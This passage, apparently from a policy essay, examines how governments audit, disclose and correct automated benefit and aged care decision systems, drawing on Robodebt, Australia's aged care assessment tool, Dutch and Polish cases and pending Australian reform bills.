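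An audit's findings also depend on what the auditor examines. In 2017 the Ombudsman examined Robodebt without ruling on whether averaging was lawful. In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had administered the aged care tool unreasonably, but did not test whether the tool's clinical results were correct or count how many were wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency learned much more by reviewing some 62,000 fraud findings, but only after people had paid the penalties.

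An auditor with access to the files could get a usable error rate from far fewer. In an invented example, an agency has decided 200,000 cases. The auditor draws 400 at random, experienced assessors decide them again without seeing the computer's answer, and they disagree with it in 40. The estimated error rate is 10 percent, and the usual 95 percent margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.029

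or about 3 percentage points. Between roughly 14,000 and 26,000 people probably got the wrong result. That would be enough for a minister to act on, and 400 assessments are a few months' work for a small team. The method has the same weakness as planted errors, because assessors who apply an unlawful rule will agree with software that applies it too. The auditor also needs a lawyer to compare the rule with the statute.

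### Publishing the rules

Bovens and Zouridis wanted agencies to publish their electronic forms, decision trees and checklists online so that people could use them to check decisions and take the agency to court. Many agencies do not even disclose that they use such systems. Australia's information commissioner looked at the websites of 23 federal agencies with legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, and nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. None had published a policy on how it used the technology. Some of the silent agencies may not be using their authority to automate, but citizens have no way to tell which ones are.

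This kind of control depends on people first knowing that software was involved. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), a law article that tests the Australian reforms against an imaginary flawed scheme, starts with how citizens would discover the automation.

The Dutch algorithm register solves that problem for the systems it lists, including the one that decides on child benefit. But the entry for that system does not disclose that the Social Insurance Bank overlooked relevant circumstances missing from its databases, as van Eck had found. Critics can use a register to identify systems to investigate, but it is a poor substitute for the investigation itself.

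Disclosure went further in Poland, where a court made the ministry release its profiling formula. Outsiders could then compare the points for each answer with the law, but the formula did not show the target shares behind it, which researchers found in internal reports. Outsiders cannot tell from a cut-off alone whether someone chose it because of evidence or because of a budget.

Publishing the Polish formula made it much easier to criticise, but critics still needed someone with the power to stop it. The constitutional court objected that parliament had left the list of personal data to a minister, which would have been a problem even if the formula had been perfectly fair. To expose a hidden target, an agency would also have to publish the reasons for its choices. Bovens and Zouridis also wanted the process of developing a system to be at least as open as the resulting rules.

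The Australian health department published information about its aged care algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. Reproducibility is a good practical standard. If an expert cannot use the published rules and a completed assessment to reach the same funding level as the department, the department has not published enough. Robodebt's central calculation would have met this standard easily, because it only involved dividing a year's income by 26.

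*AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026) reports that new Australian privacy rules take effect on 10 December 2026. In 2023 the government promised that privacy policies would have to list the types of personal information used in significant automated decisions. Megan might have learned from such a list that Centrelink was using her tax data, but not that it was averaging the data.

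### Laws written for software

Danish legislators simplify rules and define terms when they write a law, which is earlier than any auditor can act. The objection is that this changes the law to suit the software. If a British minister replaced "good reason" with a short list that a computer could apply, parliament would have made the choice openly, but claimants like Ada, whose reason was not on the list, would still lose their money.

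The Dutch traffic fines law of 1990, an older example, made fines easier to collect, but its automatic increases for late payment did the most harm to people who could not pay. The approach seems reasonable for speeding, where most of the relevant facts are in the photograph. It is much riskier for a benefit that depends on why somebody did something.

Australia is considering the opposite approach of keeping vague terms and letting computers interpret them. A 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would allow computer systems to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion and forming a state of mind. According to iTnews, former Human Rights Commissioner Ed Santow objects that automated decisions would become harder to review. The Danish method at least forces legislators to specify what they mean, whereas under the Australian bill the meaning of a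 vague term could depend on the system designers or on how a supplier trained a model.

Under the aged care law, an official formally decides each person's funding level, but must follow methods that the rules prescribe, according to emails in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). The Ombudsman concluded that assessors have no legal authority to replace the system's decision. The law itself made human review nominal here, whereas in most of the earlier cases the cause was workload, habit or the design of a screen.

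### Powers to depart from the result

Hardship clauses restore some flexibility, but only if officials are expected and able to use them. The Dutch fines agency now offers everyone a payment plan, and the Dutch benefits office began applying the childcare law less strictly in October 2019. Finnish officials, by contrast, mostly apply the fixed benefit reductions even though the law forbids unreasonable ones, and the Australian job seekers' system had no step for using the discretion parliament had granted.

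The dispute over aged care concerns a power that the government took away. Officials decided to end assessors' power to override the tool in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Some people whose health had got worse asked for a new assessment and came out with less support than before. By July 2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review. Aged Care Guide gives these outcomes for some of the requests:

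| Outcome of internal review | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |

Reviewers changed 132 of the 224 decisions they ruled on, or 59 percent. This is not the tool's overall error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a wrong result. It is still high for a system whose assessors are not allowed to correct its results on the spot.

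In 2026 the Senate passed a bill to make the tool support assessors' judgment instead of replacing it, but the lower house had not passed the bill by July. The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision if a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests. The department merely "noted" this recommendation. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a Senate committee has since called for something similar in an interim report. The government plans a narrower measure, a review route for exceptional circumstances, which should open in January 2027. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, complains that the government's remedy covers only results that are "clearly incorrect".

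The wording can determine whether an assessor may act on a bad result. In an invented case, Joan is 84, and the algorithm gives her low funding because her husband helps her wash and dress. The assessor notices that he can barely stand. Every answer is accurate and the program has added them up correctly, so the result might not count as clearly incorrect, though it is plainly not in Joan's interests. An assessor with the wider power could act that afternoon.

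There is some reason to think these assessors would use their power to override the system. The child protection teams in Colorado departed from their software because they had information of their own, and an assessor who has sat in Joan's kitchen has that too. But few assessors could end up using the power if the department made them justify every override and kept count, as the Polish ministry did.

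### Australia's missing framework

The Royal Commission made two recommendations about automation in general. The first was that the government consider a consistent legal framework, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations, and business rules and algorithms open to independent expert scrutiny. The second was that it consider creating or expanding a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. In November 2023 the government accepted both, along with the other 54 recommendations, some only in principle. Accepting the two committed the government to very little, because they only asked it to consider these steps, but it also promised to develop a comprehensive framework.

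Australia's Attorney-General's Department began with a public consultation. In its November 2024 consultation paper, *Use of automated decision making by government*, the department counted 46 instances of primary legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with safeguards and some without. The consultation closed in January 2025. In August 2025, the department was still "considering the development" of a framework, according to its *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). In July 2026, the government assigned the Attorney-General to lead that work.

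Chaney introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), it would make agencies disclose where they automate, require human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and give people a fast review. A summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) also lists risk assessments and a general ban, with exceptions, on automating discretionary judgments. The ban would conflict directly with the disability insurance bill. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes Chaney's bill as a way to carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations, but a private member's bill rarely becomes law without government support.

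In October 2026 the Ombudsman found that the health department had not complied with either recommendation. This is a little hard on the department, because the Royal Commission addressed one of them, the proposal for an oversight body, to the government as a whole. In November the government announced an AI safety regulator, with legislation expected in early 2027. The regulator is meant for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, and nothing announced so far suggests that it would audit a benefit agency's formula.

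Some narrower reforms fit the failures of Robodebt better. The government promised that its new review tribunal would have to publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, so rulings like Terry Carney's could no longer go unpublished. Within three months, departments must either finalise draft legal advice or record why they did not. But the government rejected the Royal Commission's closing suggestion to end the special secrecy of Cabinet documents. The misleading proposal that launched Robodebt was a Cabinet document, and outsiders would still be unable to read a similar proposal.

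### When staff find a faulty rule

Caseworkers often notice a bad rule before anyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that they be able to give feedback in "an open and consultative environment", and that managers have a process for responding. The government accepted the recommendation and said Services Australia already has "a variety of mechanisms". It gave no example of a rule that had changed because of staff feedback.

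On paper, the Home Office has the most detailed route for caseworkers to help correct the rules, since their reasons for rejecting IPIC recommendations are supposed to be used for this. Its instructions do not show that any rule has changed as a result. In Robodebt, the department introduced a manual check only after a Centrelink worker had gone to a journalist, and the department still kept averaging income.

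A log that links a caseworker's report to a corrected rule, and then to the other people the old rule affected, would be good evidence that the reporting route works. Software makes the last step easier than paper does, because an agency can search its records for everyone a rule affected, as Australia did when it cancelled the averaged debts.

### What the controls cost

Checks before use can delay a system that people are waiting for. If an assessment had held back the child benefit software for a year, parents would have had to fill in a long form during that time. Late checks have drawbacks too. The independent review of the aged care algorithm should report in the first half of 2027, more than a year after the tool became mandatory, and the tool's results affect older people in the meantime.

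Published rules can help people to cheat. The Home Office keeps IPIC's rules secret for this reason, and the Polish ministry told caseworkers to hide the questionnaire. The risk is real when citizens supply facts that nobody can check, such as their willingness to move house for a job, but slight when an employer or another agency supplies the facts. Secrecy also does not stop insiders from manipulating the system, as American caseworkers did when they raised foster children's scores. Where the risk is serious, an agency could show its rules to independent experts without publishing them. This would still provide the expert scrutiny the Royal Commission wanted.

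Exceptions take staff time, though perhaps less than agencies fear. If an agency makes 500,000 decisions a year, 2 percent of people ask for an exception and each request takes two hours, the work comes to 20,000 hours, enough for 12 to 13 full-time officials. Keeping exceptions consistent is harder. The health department defends its tool as a way to share limited money fairly, but if assessors in one city override it five times as often as those in another, people with the same needs will get different care. Favouritism could also return, as it did among the Boston housing staff who decided which applicants counted as emergencies.

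Bovens and Zouridis suggested combining hardship clauses with customer panels, so that recurring exceptions lead to a better rule. If dozens of assessors override the tool because a husband or wife is too frail to help, the designers can add a question about the carer's health. Joan's neighbour would then get the right result without needing a sympathetic assessor. However, each addition makes the rules longer. A program can apply a thousand exceptions reliably, but a citizen checking a decision, or a member of parliament supervising the system, has to find the one that matters.
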